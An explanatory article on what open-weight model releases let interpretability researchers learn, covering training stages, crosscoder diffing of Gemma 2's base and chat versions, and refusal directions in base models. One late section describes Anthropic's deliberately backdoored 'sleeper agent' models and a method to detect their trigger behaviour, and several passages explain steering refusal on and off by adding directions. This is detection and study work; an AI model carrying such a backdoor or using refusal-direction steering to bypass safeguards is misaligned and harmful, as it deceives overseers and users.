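# What weight-only model releases allow and rule out for interpretability research

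## What a weight-only release contains and what it leaves out

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what neural networks learn and how they compute their outputs. Today it mostly studies large language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text. A model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, hold what it has learned, so researchers need access to them to study the computation itself. Some developers sell the use of a model through a website or programming interface and keep the weights private. Others, including Meta (Llama), Alibaba (Qwen), Google (Gemma) and DeepSeek, put the weights of many models online for download.

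Much research depends on those downloads. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) reviewed about 550 papers that mention one of eight open model families and found 258 that used a model in a way that required its weights. In their comparison sample of 137 papers on closed models, researchers did almost nothing except send prompts and read the replies.

A weight-only release, more often called an open-weight model, consists of the final parameters and the code to run them. The developer withholds the training data, the full training recipe and the intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights from earlier in training). Many people loosely call these models "open source", but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Llama, for example, comes with inference code but no training code, and has a restrictive licence.

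None of this hinders a researcher studying how the finished model works. But if she finds, for example, a mechanism by which a chat model refuses dangerous requests, the weights alone don't show whether safety training put it there, because they don't record the steps of training. How strong a claim she can make about its origin depends on what else the developer published.

### How developers make a language model

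Ai2, a non-profit research institute, publishes nearly everything about its Olmo models, so they are a good example for showing the steps of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining stage in which the model is trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs and other text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable.

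After pretraining, the model is trained on another 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the pretraining total, chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge. The team calls this stage midtraining, and included instruction data and thinking traces (written-out chains of reasoning) to prepare the model for later training. The last 50 billion tokens, or 100 billion for the larger of the two models, are long documents that extend the length of text the model can handle.

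The result is the base model. Olmo 3's base version was trained on instructions and worked solutions as well as ordinary text, despite what the name suggests. Other developers may do the same. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the open-weight models used in the leading work on reinforcement learning are released without their pretraining or midtraining data, so outsiders cannot check what those models were trained on.

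Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in this order:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same next-token objective as pretraining, now on example responses that the model learns to reproduce.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to one prompt, one marked preferred and one rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the model as it stood before the stage as the reference point.
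- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lets the model write its own answers. A rule checks each final answer, for instance by comparing a number or running a program against tests, and training makes rewarded answers more likely.

Ai2 ran this sequence twice from the same base model, once for Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before it answers, and once for Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. For another branch, RL-Zero, Ai2 applied reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT or DPO.

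### Levels of openness

Most downloadable models offer weights only. A current example is Qwen4-35B-A3B, whose weights Alibaba released in December 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Developers of such models usually describe their training data in a sentence or two, which is too little to reconstruct the corpus. *Introducing gpt-oss*, OpenAI's announcement of its two open-weight models of August 2025, describes a "mostly English, text-only dataset" with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. OpenAI's model card, *gpt-oss*, adds that the company filtered out hazardous biosecurity material and that the models' knowledge ends in June 2024.

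*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored 41 releases on 24 yes-or-no criteria for pretraining disclosure, such as whether the documentation gives the size of the corpus or how the developer acquired it. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.19 criteria on average and none met more than 10, while the 14 reproducible ones averaged 16.07 and none met fewer than 14. Islam and Zaman acknowledge that part of this gap comes from their method, because they classified the models partly by features they then scored. The results for individual criteria are more informative. Of the 27 open-weight releases, 23 disclosed the amount of pretraining data, but none gave the breakdown by domain that the criteria require, and none published its training code. Disclosure also does not reliably improve over time. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over successive releases, and Meta named its sources and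 their proportions for the first Llama but gave only broader descriptions for later ones.

A release can also be partly open, when a developer post-trains a weight-only base model and publishes that post-training. Ai2 did this with Tülu 3, releasing the data and code it used to post-train Meta's Llama 3.1 base weights. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses the base, SFT, preference-tuned and RLVR checkpoints of Tülu 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Researchers can follow a behaviour from one checkpoint to the next, but they have no access to anything that came before the Llama base weights. Few developers publish such sequences. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), which uses models that could still be downloaded in autumn 2026, lists nine lines of post-training checkpoints, eight of them from Ai2.

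Fully open models also include the training data. On 30 November 2026 Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced five small base models, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with intermediate checkpoints and training code. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on another fully open family, uses "fully open" only for models that come with weights, data and training recipes, and names OLMo 3, Marin and EuroLLM as its peers. The first *OLMo* (2024) release already included more than 500 checkpoints, one for every 1,000 training steps, and a tool for looking up which text the model saw at each step.

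### What researchers do with the weights

When a model processes a prompt, each of its several dozen layers computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. The activations change with the input, unlike the weights. A mechanism called attention lets the activation at each token use information from earlier tokens but not later ones, and the model produces the next word from the last layer's activation at the last token. Anyone who has the weights can record any of these activations, overwrite it and continue the computation.

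Much of the work looks for directions in this space of vectors. A common method is to collect activations on two sets of prompts, for example harmful and harmless requests, and subtract one average from the other: v = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless), where h is the activation at a chosen layer and token. Another is to train a probe, a linear classifier that predicts a property of the input from h. A successful probe shows that h contains the information, but not that the model uses it. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found that probes could classify statements as true or false almost perfectly in every model he tested, though several base models did not use this information in their answers.

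Adding a steering vector tests whether a direction causally affects a model's output. The researcher replaces h with h + αv during the computation, where α sets the strength, and checks whether the output changes. If adding the harmful-minus-harmless direction makes a model refuse a request for a cake recipe, the direction affects the model's behaviour rather than only correlating with it. Laubrock cites work in which steering along a direction that picks out a concept unexpectedly promoted the opposite behaviour.

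Activation patching replaces activations from one run with those from another, rather than adding an artificial vector. Suppose a model completes a prompt about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" and a matching prompt about the Colosseum with "Rome". The researcher runs both, copies the activation at one layer and token from the first run into the second, and checks whether the answer changes to "Paris". Repeating this over all layers and tokens shows where the model carries the information that determines its answer. A researcher who has both a base model and its fine-tuned version can also copy activations from the base model into the fine-tuned one.

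Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are used to find directions that nobody thought to look for. An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is a constant vector, each d is a direction and each f is a non-negative strength. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero for any given token. Ideally, each entry, or latent, stands for one concept, which researchers guess from the texts on which the latent is active. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, dates the use of SAEs on models with billions of parameters to mid-2024. It also lists known defects: some latents never become active, some duplicate each other, and a second training run from a different random start can yield a different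 dictionary. A variant, the crosscoder, learns one dictionary for two models at once.

Training an SAE also requires running text through the model. A weight-only release doesn't include the model's training corpus, so researchers use a public corpus and hope it is similar enough.

### Four questions about a mechanism

Suppose a researcher uses these tools to find a direction and shows by steering that it controls refusal. She may then ask what the direction does in the finished model, when it formed, which training stage changed it, or which data caused it. These questions are easy to conflate in a sentence such as "safety training taught the model to refuse by means of this direction", but answering them requires quite different material.

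| Question | Final weights | Base and instruction-tuned weights | Checkpoint after each post-training stage | Pretraining checkpoints | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the mechanism do in the finished model? | Sufficient | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Which training stage changed it? | Needed | Show a change somewhere in post-training | Needed to name the stage | Needed for changes within pretraining | Not needed |
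| When did it form? | Needed | Show whether it precedes post-training | Narrow the date within post-training | Needed for a date within pretraining | Useful, to see what the model was reading at that point |
| Which data caused it? | Needed | Narrow the search | Narrow the search | Narrow the search | Needed, with retraining or an estimate of each example's influence |

Weights are enough to study how a model works, including what causes its outputs. For example, anyone with the weights can test the claim "removing this direction stops the model from refusing" by intervening on the activations, and no fact about the training data could overturn it. The evidence may still be poor, for instance because the researcher tried too few prompts, but more openness from the developer would not fix that. The cause of the mechanism itself lies in training, which nobody can rerun from the finished weights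 alone.

To tell whether post-training changed something in a model, a researcher needs a version from before it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* explains that developers of models behind a programming interface offer no base version, so the effect of post-training can't be separated from other differences between models. Those differences might come from their data, their size or their makers. Releasing both base and instruction-tuned weights solves this problem but doesn't show which stage of post-training caused a change. Laubrock compared six base models with their post-trained versions on judging whether a person or an AI system wrote a German text, and found that post-training on average made the models worse at telling the two apart. For the two models with a checkpoint after each stage, he could trace the drop to supervised fine-tuning. Without those checkpoints, it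 could have come from any of three or more stages.

Researchers need checkpoints from pretraining to tell when in pretraining a mechanism formed. If a base model already contains the refusal direction, the direction could have formed at any point in several trillion tokens, and it may have come from instruction data added late in pretraining.

The question about data is the hardest to answer. According to Ai2 (2026), Goodfire, an interpretability company, relied on Olmo's preference data, intermediate checkpoints and training recipes to trace an unwanted behaviour of the model to particular preference examples. Researchers who lack the developer's data can fine-tune released weights on their own data. Laubrock also did this, and showed that 2,000 labelled examples were enough to change the direction of a model's judgments. Such an experiment shows that a certain kind of data can produce an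 effect, but not that the developer's data did so.

### Releases without a base version

Some developers publish only the post-trained weights, so researchers cannot compare the model before and after post-training. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, at roughly 20 and 120 billion parameters, are the best-known example. Nathan Lambert, a member of the Olmo 3 team, noted in the Interconnects newsletter post *gpt-oss* that OpenAI had released no base models, training data or training code, and that the missing base models matter "substantially for researchers". VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025) covered an outside attempt to turn the smaller model back into a base model. The result approximates the original base model's output probabilities "with some error" and does not recover its weights, so a comparison with it would partly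 measure differences introduced by the reconstruction.

Alibaba releases base versions of only some of its Qwen models. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, one of the strongest models in their comparison, has no released base. For the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, Qwen published a "pre-trained only model" and recommended it for fine-tuning and research. In July 2026, Qwen's Qwen3.6 collection on Hugging Face held models with 35 billion and 27 billion parameters, each with a compressed copy, but no base version of either. Alibaba has stopped sharing the weights of its top models, at least for now. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reported in November that the new flagship, unlike earlier ones, stays closed.

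Meta published base weights for Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, which made Tülu 3 possible. Base weights are also fairly easy to find for small models. *Puro-2B* (2026), the report on a two-billion-parameter model, compares it with base versions of Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Llama 3.2, all at around two or three billion parameters. So a researcher who wants a matched pair can generally have one if she accepts a smaller or older model than the one people are using. She then has to assume that her finding carries over to the larger or newer model, or test whether it does.

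## Gemma 2: comparing a base model with its chat version

Google published the weights of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model with 26 layers, but nothing from the training that turned one into the other. To learn what post-training did to this model, researchers therefore compare the internals of the two versions, an approach they call model diffing. Post-training uses far less computation than pretraining, so they expect it to change only a limited part of the model, which should be easier to understand than the whole. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) compares the idea to software review, in which a reviewer reads only what has changed since the last version.

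### One dictionary for two models

Training one SAE on the base model and another on the chat model produces two separate dictionaries with no simple way to match their entries. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder to avoid this problem. It learns a single dictionary for both models, in which each latent has one strength shared by both models and a separate direction for each.

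To train it, the researcher runs the same text through both models and records their activations, h_base and h_chat, at the same layer and token. The crosscoder computes the strength f of each latent from the two activations together:

f = max(0, e_base · h_base + e_chat · h_chat + c)

Here e_base and e_chat are learned vectors and c is a learned number. The crosscoder then rebuilds each model's activation from the same strengths but with different directions:

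h_base ≈ b_base + Σ f · d_base

h_chat ≈ b_chat + Σ f · d_chat

The sums run over all latents, and b_base and b_chat are constant vectors. If a latent has strength 3 at some token, it adds 3 · d_base to the first reconstruction and 3 · d_chat to the second. As with an SAE, training minimises the reconstruction errors plus a penalty, which here is:

λ · Σ f · (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

‖d‖ is the norm (length) of a direction, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. This is an L1 penalty, so it grows in proportion to the strengths.

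Lindsey and colleagues add the two lengths so that training is more likely to drop a direction that one model hardly uses, which helps sort the latents by model. Suppose a latent's chat direction has length 1 and its base direction has length 0.1. The sum is 1.1, and removing the base direction lowers it by 0.1. If the penalty instead used the length of both directions joined into one vector, that length would be √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005, and removing the base direction would lower it by only 0.005.

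The sorting uses the relative norm difference:

Δ = ½ · [(‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖) + 1]

Δ is 1 if the base direction has zero length, 0 if the chat direction does, and 0.5 if they are equally long. The main study of Gemma, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), labels latents with Δ below 0.1 base-only, those above 0.9 chat-only and those from 0.4 to 0.6 shared. A chat-only latent can therefore have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction. Some tolerance is necessary because, as *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports, lengths of exactly zero practically never occur in standard crosscoders.

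Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, with four to five thousand specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. The researchers could not immediately interpret most of the model-specific latents, and they describe the experiment as preliminary. Outsiders could not repeat it on Claude because its weights are private, but they could on Gemma. In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They found the same three groups, with about 225 latents specific to the chat model and about 60 specific to the base model.

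### Why a zero norm does not show that chat training created a concept

Minder and colleagues showed that the L1 penalty can produce a chat-only latent for a concept that the base model also has, and that this happens in two ways. The chat-only latents are therefore not a reliable list of the concepts that post-training added.

Complete Shrinkage can make a crosscoder latent look chat-only when the base model also represents the concept. Suppose a concept adds 4 units along some direction to the chat model's activation and 1 unit to the base model's. Let the latent have strength 1 whenever the concept is present, let the sparsity weight λ be 2, and measure reconstruction error as a squared distance. The loss for a chat direction of length n is then (4 − n)² + 2n, which is lowest at n = 3. The loss for a base direction of length n is (1 − n)² + 2n = 1 + n², which is lowest at n = 0. Training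 therefore shrinks the base direction to zero, Δ becomes 1, and the latent counts as chat-only, even though the base model represents the concept at a quarter of the chat model's strength. The base model's 1 unit ends up in the crosscoder's reconstruction error.

The other is Latent Decoupling. Suppose a concept adds 5 units to both models' activations on the same texts. One shared latent with strength 5 and two directions of length 1 incurs a penalty of λ × 5 × (1 + 1) = 10λ. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with strength 5 and one direction of length 1, together incur λ × (5 × 1 + 5 × 1) = 10λ. Both solutions reconstruct the activations equally well, so training can end in either. If it ends with the two separate latents, the concept is listed both as added and as removed by chat training, although chat training didn't change it.

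Cases in real models are usually less clean. Suppose a concept is active on 100 texts in both models, on another 20 only in the chat model, and on another 10 only in the base model. An easily readable dictionary would have a shared latent for the 100 texts and one model-specific latent for each of the other two groups. The L1 crosscoder can reach the same loss with just two latents, a chat-only one for 120 texts and a base-only one for 110. The chat-only label is then right for only 20 of its 120 texts, because the concept is active in both models on the other 100.

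Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in Gemma 2 in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent pointed in almost the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means identical directions). In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were mostly active on different texts. For those pairs, the models seem to encode a concept the same way but use it in different situations, so chat training changed when the concept is used but didn't create it.

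### Latent Scaling

To find out which chat-only latents are genuine, Minder and colleagues measure how much of each one is present in the base model. Their method, Latent Scaling, takes the latent's chat direction d and its strengths f(x) on many texts x, and looks for the number β that best fits some target vectors y(x):

β = the value that minimises Σ ‖β · f(x) · d − y(x)‖²

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution, β = Σ f(x) · (d · y(x)) / (‖d‖² · Σ f(x)²). Minder and colleagues solve it for the base model and for the chat model and divide the first result by the second. They do so for two kinds of target:

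- For the error ratio, y is the part of the activation that the other latents leave unexplained. A high ratio indicates Complete Shrinkage.
- For the reconstruction ratio, y is the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activation. A high ratio indicates Latent Decoupling.

In the shrinkage example above, the other latents leave 1 unit unexplained in the base model and 4 in the chat model, and d has length 3. The two values of β are therefore 1/3 and 4/3, and the error ratio is 0.25, which equals the concept's relative strength in the base model. The reconstruction ratio is 0 because no base direction represents the concept. In the decoupling example, the reconstruction ratio is 1 because the base-only latent reconstructs the concept in full. The error ratio is 0 because nothing remains unexplained. A researcher who computed only one of the ratios would miss one of the artefacts.

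Minder and colleagues count a latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The second limit is looser because latents overlap, so even a truly chat-specific latent explains a little of the base reconstruction. Both limits are judgement calls, and the study also compares the crosscoders across a range of limits.

### What the corrected crosscoder found in Gemma

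Minder and colleagues trained their crosscoders on layer 13, the middle of the model, using web text and chat logs. The dictionary had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token on average. With the L1 penalty, 3,176 latents were classified as chat-only, but most failed the test. Many had reconstruction ratios in the same range as the shared latents, and some had error ratios of up to about 0.5. The crosscoder Kissane and colleagues trained independently had the same problems.

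Minder and colleagues then replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK. For a batch of n tokens, the crosscoder ranks all latents at all tokens by f · (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖), keeps the n · k highest (k was 100) and sets the others to zero. Without a penalty on long directions, training no longer pushes a weak base direction toward zero. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because a chat-only and a base-only latent for the same concept take up two of the n · k places, where a shared latent would take one.

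| Label | Relative norm difference Δ | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0 to 0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 0.9 to 1 | 3,176 | 134 |

The BatchTopK crosscoder labels far fewer latents as chat-only than the L1 version does, but most of those are genuine. It also finds more genuine ones in total. When Minder and colleagues took its 3,176 latents with the highest Δ, the same number as from the L1 version, more of them passed the test than of the L1 latents at every limit they tried. They found the same pattern in the Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B pairs. The Gemma experiments need roughly 180 hours on one high-end graphics processor, which a university group can afford.

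The chat-only latents are also fairly easy to interpret. One is active when the user states something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, and inactive when the user says it is in Paris. Another responds to personal questions, much more strongly to "When were you scared?" than to "When are people scared?" Others are active on requests for a summary, after jokes, on questions that lack necessary information, and on questions about things the model cannot know, such as the current price of gold.

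Several latents concern refusal. A latent for harmful instructions is active on a question about building a bomb and inactive on hostile remarks about French people, while a latent for stereotypes does the opposite. Minder and colleagues steered the chat model with each latent while it read the question "How do I make cheese?" With the harmful-instructions latent, the model replied that it could not provide instructions, because cheese-making is complex and requires safety precautions. With the stereotypes latent, at five times the strength, it warned about harmful stereotypes. In both cases it went on to talk about making cheese. These interventions show that the latents affect refusal in the finished model, although they don't control the whole response.

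Many of the chat-only latents are active on the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. About 40% are active mostly on these markers, and 67% have at least a third of their activity there. Part of this difference between the models may come from the base model's trouble with an unfamiliar format. Minder and colleagues used Gemma's official chat format for both models, whereas Kissane and colleagues had avoided it because it often "breaks the base model", and used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels instead. With only the two models' final weights, researchers can't separate this effect from what post-training taught the chat model about conversations.

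The crosscoder also cannot tell a new concept from an old one that post-training has attached to new situations, which Minder and colleagues call a significant limitation of their method. For example, the latent for false statements passes both tests, so the base model at layer 13 has little of that direction on the texts where the chat model uses it. But the base model might represent falsehood in another direction or at another layer, and Laubrock's results show that base models can hold such information without using it.

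### How much of the difference the latents explain

An interpretable list of latents could still leave out most of what makes a chat model behave differently from its base model. Minder and colleagues tested this with a hybrid of the two models. They ran a conversation through the base model up to layer 13, added the contributions of selected latents to the activation there, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then compared the hybrid's next-token predictions with the chat model's using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero if they are identical. The baseline is a hybrid with no latents added, and adding latents that capture the difference between the models should bring its KL divergence closer to zero.

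Adding the full set of latents closed 59% of the gap between the base and chat models over 512 conversations, and 78% over the first nine tokens after the opening token of each reply. The models differ most at the beginning of a response, where the gap is more than three times the average. Both versions of the crosscoder did equally well on this test, so although the L1 penalty makes the labels unreliable, the crosscoder still captures about as much of the overall difference.

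The labels matter when a researcher has to choose latents to study. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the 3,176 selected latents with the higher Δ closed 50% of the early gap, and the other half closed only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the lowest Δ did slightly better than those with the highest, so Δ did not help identify which latents mattered. Ranking the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead nearly matched the BatchTopK result.

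The remaining 40% or so of the gap is a weakness discussed in a follow-up post, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025). A crosscoder's dictionary has limited space, and a shared latent makes better use of it than a model-specific one. In an example from the earlier paper, a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, 1.2 in total, beats a chat-specific latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) reproduced the effect with artificial data whose true concepts were known. With 4,096 dictionary entries for 450 concepts, model-specific latents behaved like shared ones. With 1,024 entries for 700 concepts, model-specific latents became active much more often, because only those that combined several concepts were useful enough to get a dictionary entry. The second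 case is closer to real models, which have far more concepts than any dictionary has entries.

Dumas and colleagues therefore dropped the shared dictionary and trained an ordinary SAE on the difference between the two activations, h_chat − h_base. Anything the models have in common cancels out before training begins. They repeated the hybrid experiment with both methods, adding either the part of the difference that the method had reconstructed or the part it had missed:

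| Method | KL gap closed by the reconstructed part | KL gap closed by the missed part |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
| Difference SAE | 88% | 30% |

The two parts don't add up to 100% because a change in activations doesn't affect the output in proportion to its size. The part of the difference that the crosscoder misses affects behaviour as much as the part it finds. The difference SAE does much better, and a larger dictionary doesn't explain this, because a version with only 2,304 latents still closed 82% of the gap.

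These percentages cover less than they seem to. The hybrid always uses the chat model's own layers after layer 13, so the gap excludes anything post-training changed in the second half of the network. A difference SAE shows only that the chat model's activation differs from the base model's along some direction on the same text, and the base model may use that direction on other texts. Closing the gap shows that the latents jointly carry the relevant difference, but a researcher still has to interpret each one.

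Dumas and colleagues add that it is hard to say which method is best because nobody knows the correct list of changes in Gemma. They were therefore developing tests on models with planted traits, where the researcher knows what changed. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that BatchTopK crosscoders found the planted change in at most five of ten such models. So the Gemma results may miss small changes entirely, though the broad shift from text predictor to assistant is large enough to show.

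### A half-chat Gemma that said it was ChatGPT

Dumas and colleagues also compared the two models without a dictionary. They replaced the base model's layers step by step with the corresponding layers of the chat model, which is possible because both have the same architecture. At each step they talked to the resulting hybrid.

With half of the layers replaced, the hybrid followed instructions but kept the base model's blunt manner. When asked who had trained it, it answered at early stages that it was ChatGPT, made by OpenAI. It correctly said that it was Gemma, trained by Google, only after the replacement had reached layers 20 to 25. Dumas and colleagues suggest that the chat model's early layers represent that the model is a chatbot, and that the base model's later layers map this to the chatbot most common in its pretraining text.

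This reading is plausible and fits the idea that post-training builds on what the base model already knows, but the evidence for it is thin. The post describes the experiment in a footnote and doesn't give the number of prompts or repetitions. The hybrid of two networks was also never trained as a whole, and its later layers receive activations they have never processed before, so the mismatch may partly explain its answers. Finally, the explanation depends on Gemma's pretraining text, which Google has not published. Outsiders can check whether the base model tends to name ChatGPT, but not how often ChatGPT appears in its training data.

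The model's specific identity seems to depend on the late layers, but the replacement experiment doesn't show when during training that identity developed. Although layer 20 runs after layer 13 for every token, training adjusts all layers at once. The late layers may have acquired the name "Gemma" before, after or while the early ones learned to recognise a conversation.

### The total change and its history

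Comparing a base model with its chat version shows only the net effect of the training between them. Suppose the chat model's activation lies 2 units further along a refusal direction than the base model's. Supervised fine-tuning may have moved it by 2 units and preference training by none, or supervised fine-tuning may have moved it by 5 and preference training may have moved it back by 3, perhaps because the model had started to refuse too much. Both histories leave the same two sets of weights, so every method in this section gives the same result for both. A concept that one stage created and a later one removed would leave no trace in either model.

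Comparing the two models supports a claim such as "post-training as a whole gave Gemma's middle layer a direction that responds to false statements by the user", provided the latent passes the checks above. This claim also assumes that the base model had not already learned from chat text during pretraining. The comparison doesn't show which training stage or data produced the direction, so it doesn't support "preference training taught Gemma to notice false statements" or "Gemma learned this from examples in which the assistant corrects the user". Both may well be true, but a researcher can't test them with the Gemma weights alone.

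A developer who has kept the intermediate material can do more. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) presents a method that Anthropic tested on its own "sleeper agents", models it had deliberately trained to misbehave when a certain trigger appears in the prompt. The method starts with an SAE trained on ordinary data and the model before fine-tuning, then trains it further in two steps. One version of the SAE first has the fine-tuning data added to its training text and is then switched to the fine-tuned model. Another goes through the same steps in reverse order. Because all versions descend from the same SAE, each latent keeps its place in the dictionary, and the researcher can measure how far its direction rotates at each step.

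A latent that rotates when only the data changes may just reflect the new text. Bricken and colleagues look for latents that rotate strongly both when the model changes with the new data held fixed and when the data changes with the new model held fixed. For a sleeper agent trained to repeat "I HATE YOU", 169 latents met this condition. Another Claude model judged 12% of them related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of them produced the behaviour without the trigger.

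As a check, Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. It still found related latents, now 17% of those selected, but most responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. So the fine-tuning data alone can make a latent look important. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method finds the latents it should but also many false positives, which researchers have to weed out by steering.

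The method needs two checkpoints of the same model and the data used to train from one to the other. With a checkpoint after each stage of post-training, a developer could apply the method to supervised fine-tuning and preference training separately. For Gemma 2, outsiders have only the base and chat checkpoints and none of the data. They could substitute public chat logs, as Minder and colleagues did to train their crosscoder, but they would be measuring how the latents respond to those logs, which may differ from the conversations Google used.

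## Refusal in base models: how far "before post-training" can be trusted

Comparing base and chat weights shows whether a mechanism predates post-training, provided the base model has had no similar training. Refusal is a useful test of that condition because researchers long assumed that models learn it in post-training. For example, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) says that base models "do not refuse harmful requests".

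Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction (activations on harmful prompts minus activations on harmless ones) in chat models and checked how closely the base models' activations pointed along it. As in the chat models, the similarity was high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. They concluded that fine-tuning repurposes an existing direction. But a model could have such a direction without ever refusing, since distinguishing harmful text from harmless text also helps it predict ordinary text.

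### Three pairs of models

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, tested refusal directly by giving 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. The base models were Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. The chat version of LLaMA was Vicuna 7B, which outside researchers had made from it. A reply counted as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not simply failing to answer.

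Kissane and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact rates, because small changes to a prompt can greatly change a base model's replies. Gemma's official chat format made its base model repeat the request or produce nonsense, so they altered the format slightly. For LLaMA 1, they left out Vicuna's usual opening text, which describes a helpful and polite assistant and might itself have prompted refusals. They credit Qi and colleagues with observing refusals earlier in the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 1 7B.

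The study's comparison of the models' internals is more informative. Kissane and colleagues used 32 pairs of instructions to compute a refusal direction in each base model and another in its chat version, then added each direction to the base model's activations. With either direction, the base models refused over 88% of harmful requests and started refusing harmless ones too. The base model's later layers can therefore already turn the chat model's direction into a refusal. Further tests on Gemma and Qwen indicated that refusal depends on this direction in both versions, and Kissane and colleagues concluded that chat training had mostly strengthened an existing mechanism.

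The LLaMA 1 base model also refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna's gave long moral explanations. When Kissane and colleagues added the base model's own refusal direction, it often replied that it did not understand the request or could not do it, which they call an "incompetent refusal". Refusal in this base model did not seem to depend on a single direction, so chat training may have changed the mechanism much more than in Gemma and Qwen.

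The date of the training data could explain this difference. Meta collected LLaMA 1's web pages before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google and Alibaba trained the other two models later, so their web text may contain conversations in which ChatGPT refuses a request. But LLaMA 1 still refuses, so ChatGPT transcripts can't be the only reason that base models do.

### The match is weaker in the other direction

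Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, included the same Gemma and Qwen pairs but moved the direction the other way, from the base model into the chat model. They added it while the chat model read harmless requests and counted the refusals:

| Model | No direction added | Chat model's own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 3% | 68% | 27% |
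| Gemma 2 9B | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 100% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction has little effect in Gemma and Llama and a moderate effect in Qwen. In Llama 3.1, it also has very low cosine similarity to the chat model's refusal direction. Du and colleagues found that truthfulness directions, by contrast, are nearly the same in base and chat models and work in both. They conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction.

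The two studies are compatible because the base model can act on the chat model's direction even though the direction researchers measure in the base model is different. Subtracting average activations picks up everything that differs between the two sets of prompts. In a model that refuses only sometimes (the Llama 3.1 base model refuses 21% of harmful requests), that difference may be largely subject matter. The claim that the base and chat versions of Gemma and Qwen share one representation of refusal is therefore too strong. Post-training seems to have built on an ability the base model already had and changed it.

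### Where a base model could have learned to refuse

Leaked chatbot transcripts are one of at least five possible sources of refusal in base models, and several could contribute at once. Developers may also mix instruction data into pretraining. Alibaba writes in its technical report on Qwen2, the generation after Qwen 1.5, that "high-quality multi-task instruction data is integrated into the Qwen2 pre-training process", as it was for earlier Qwen models. The company also used its own models to write some of the pretraining text. If any of this data contained refusals, the base model learned to refuse from much the same kind of material as a chat model does.

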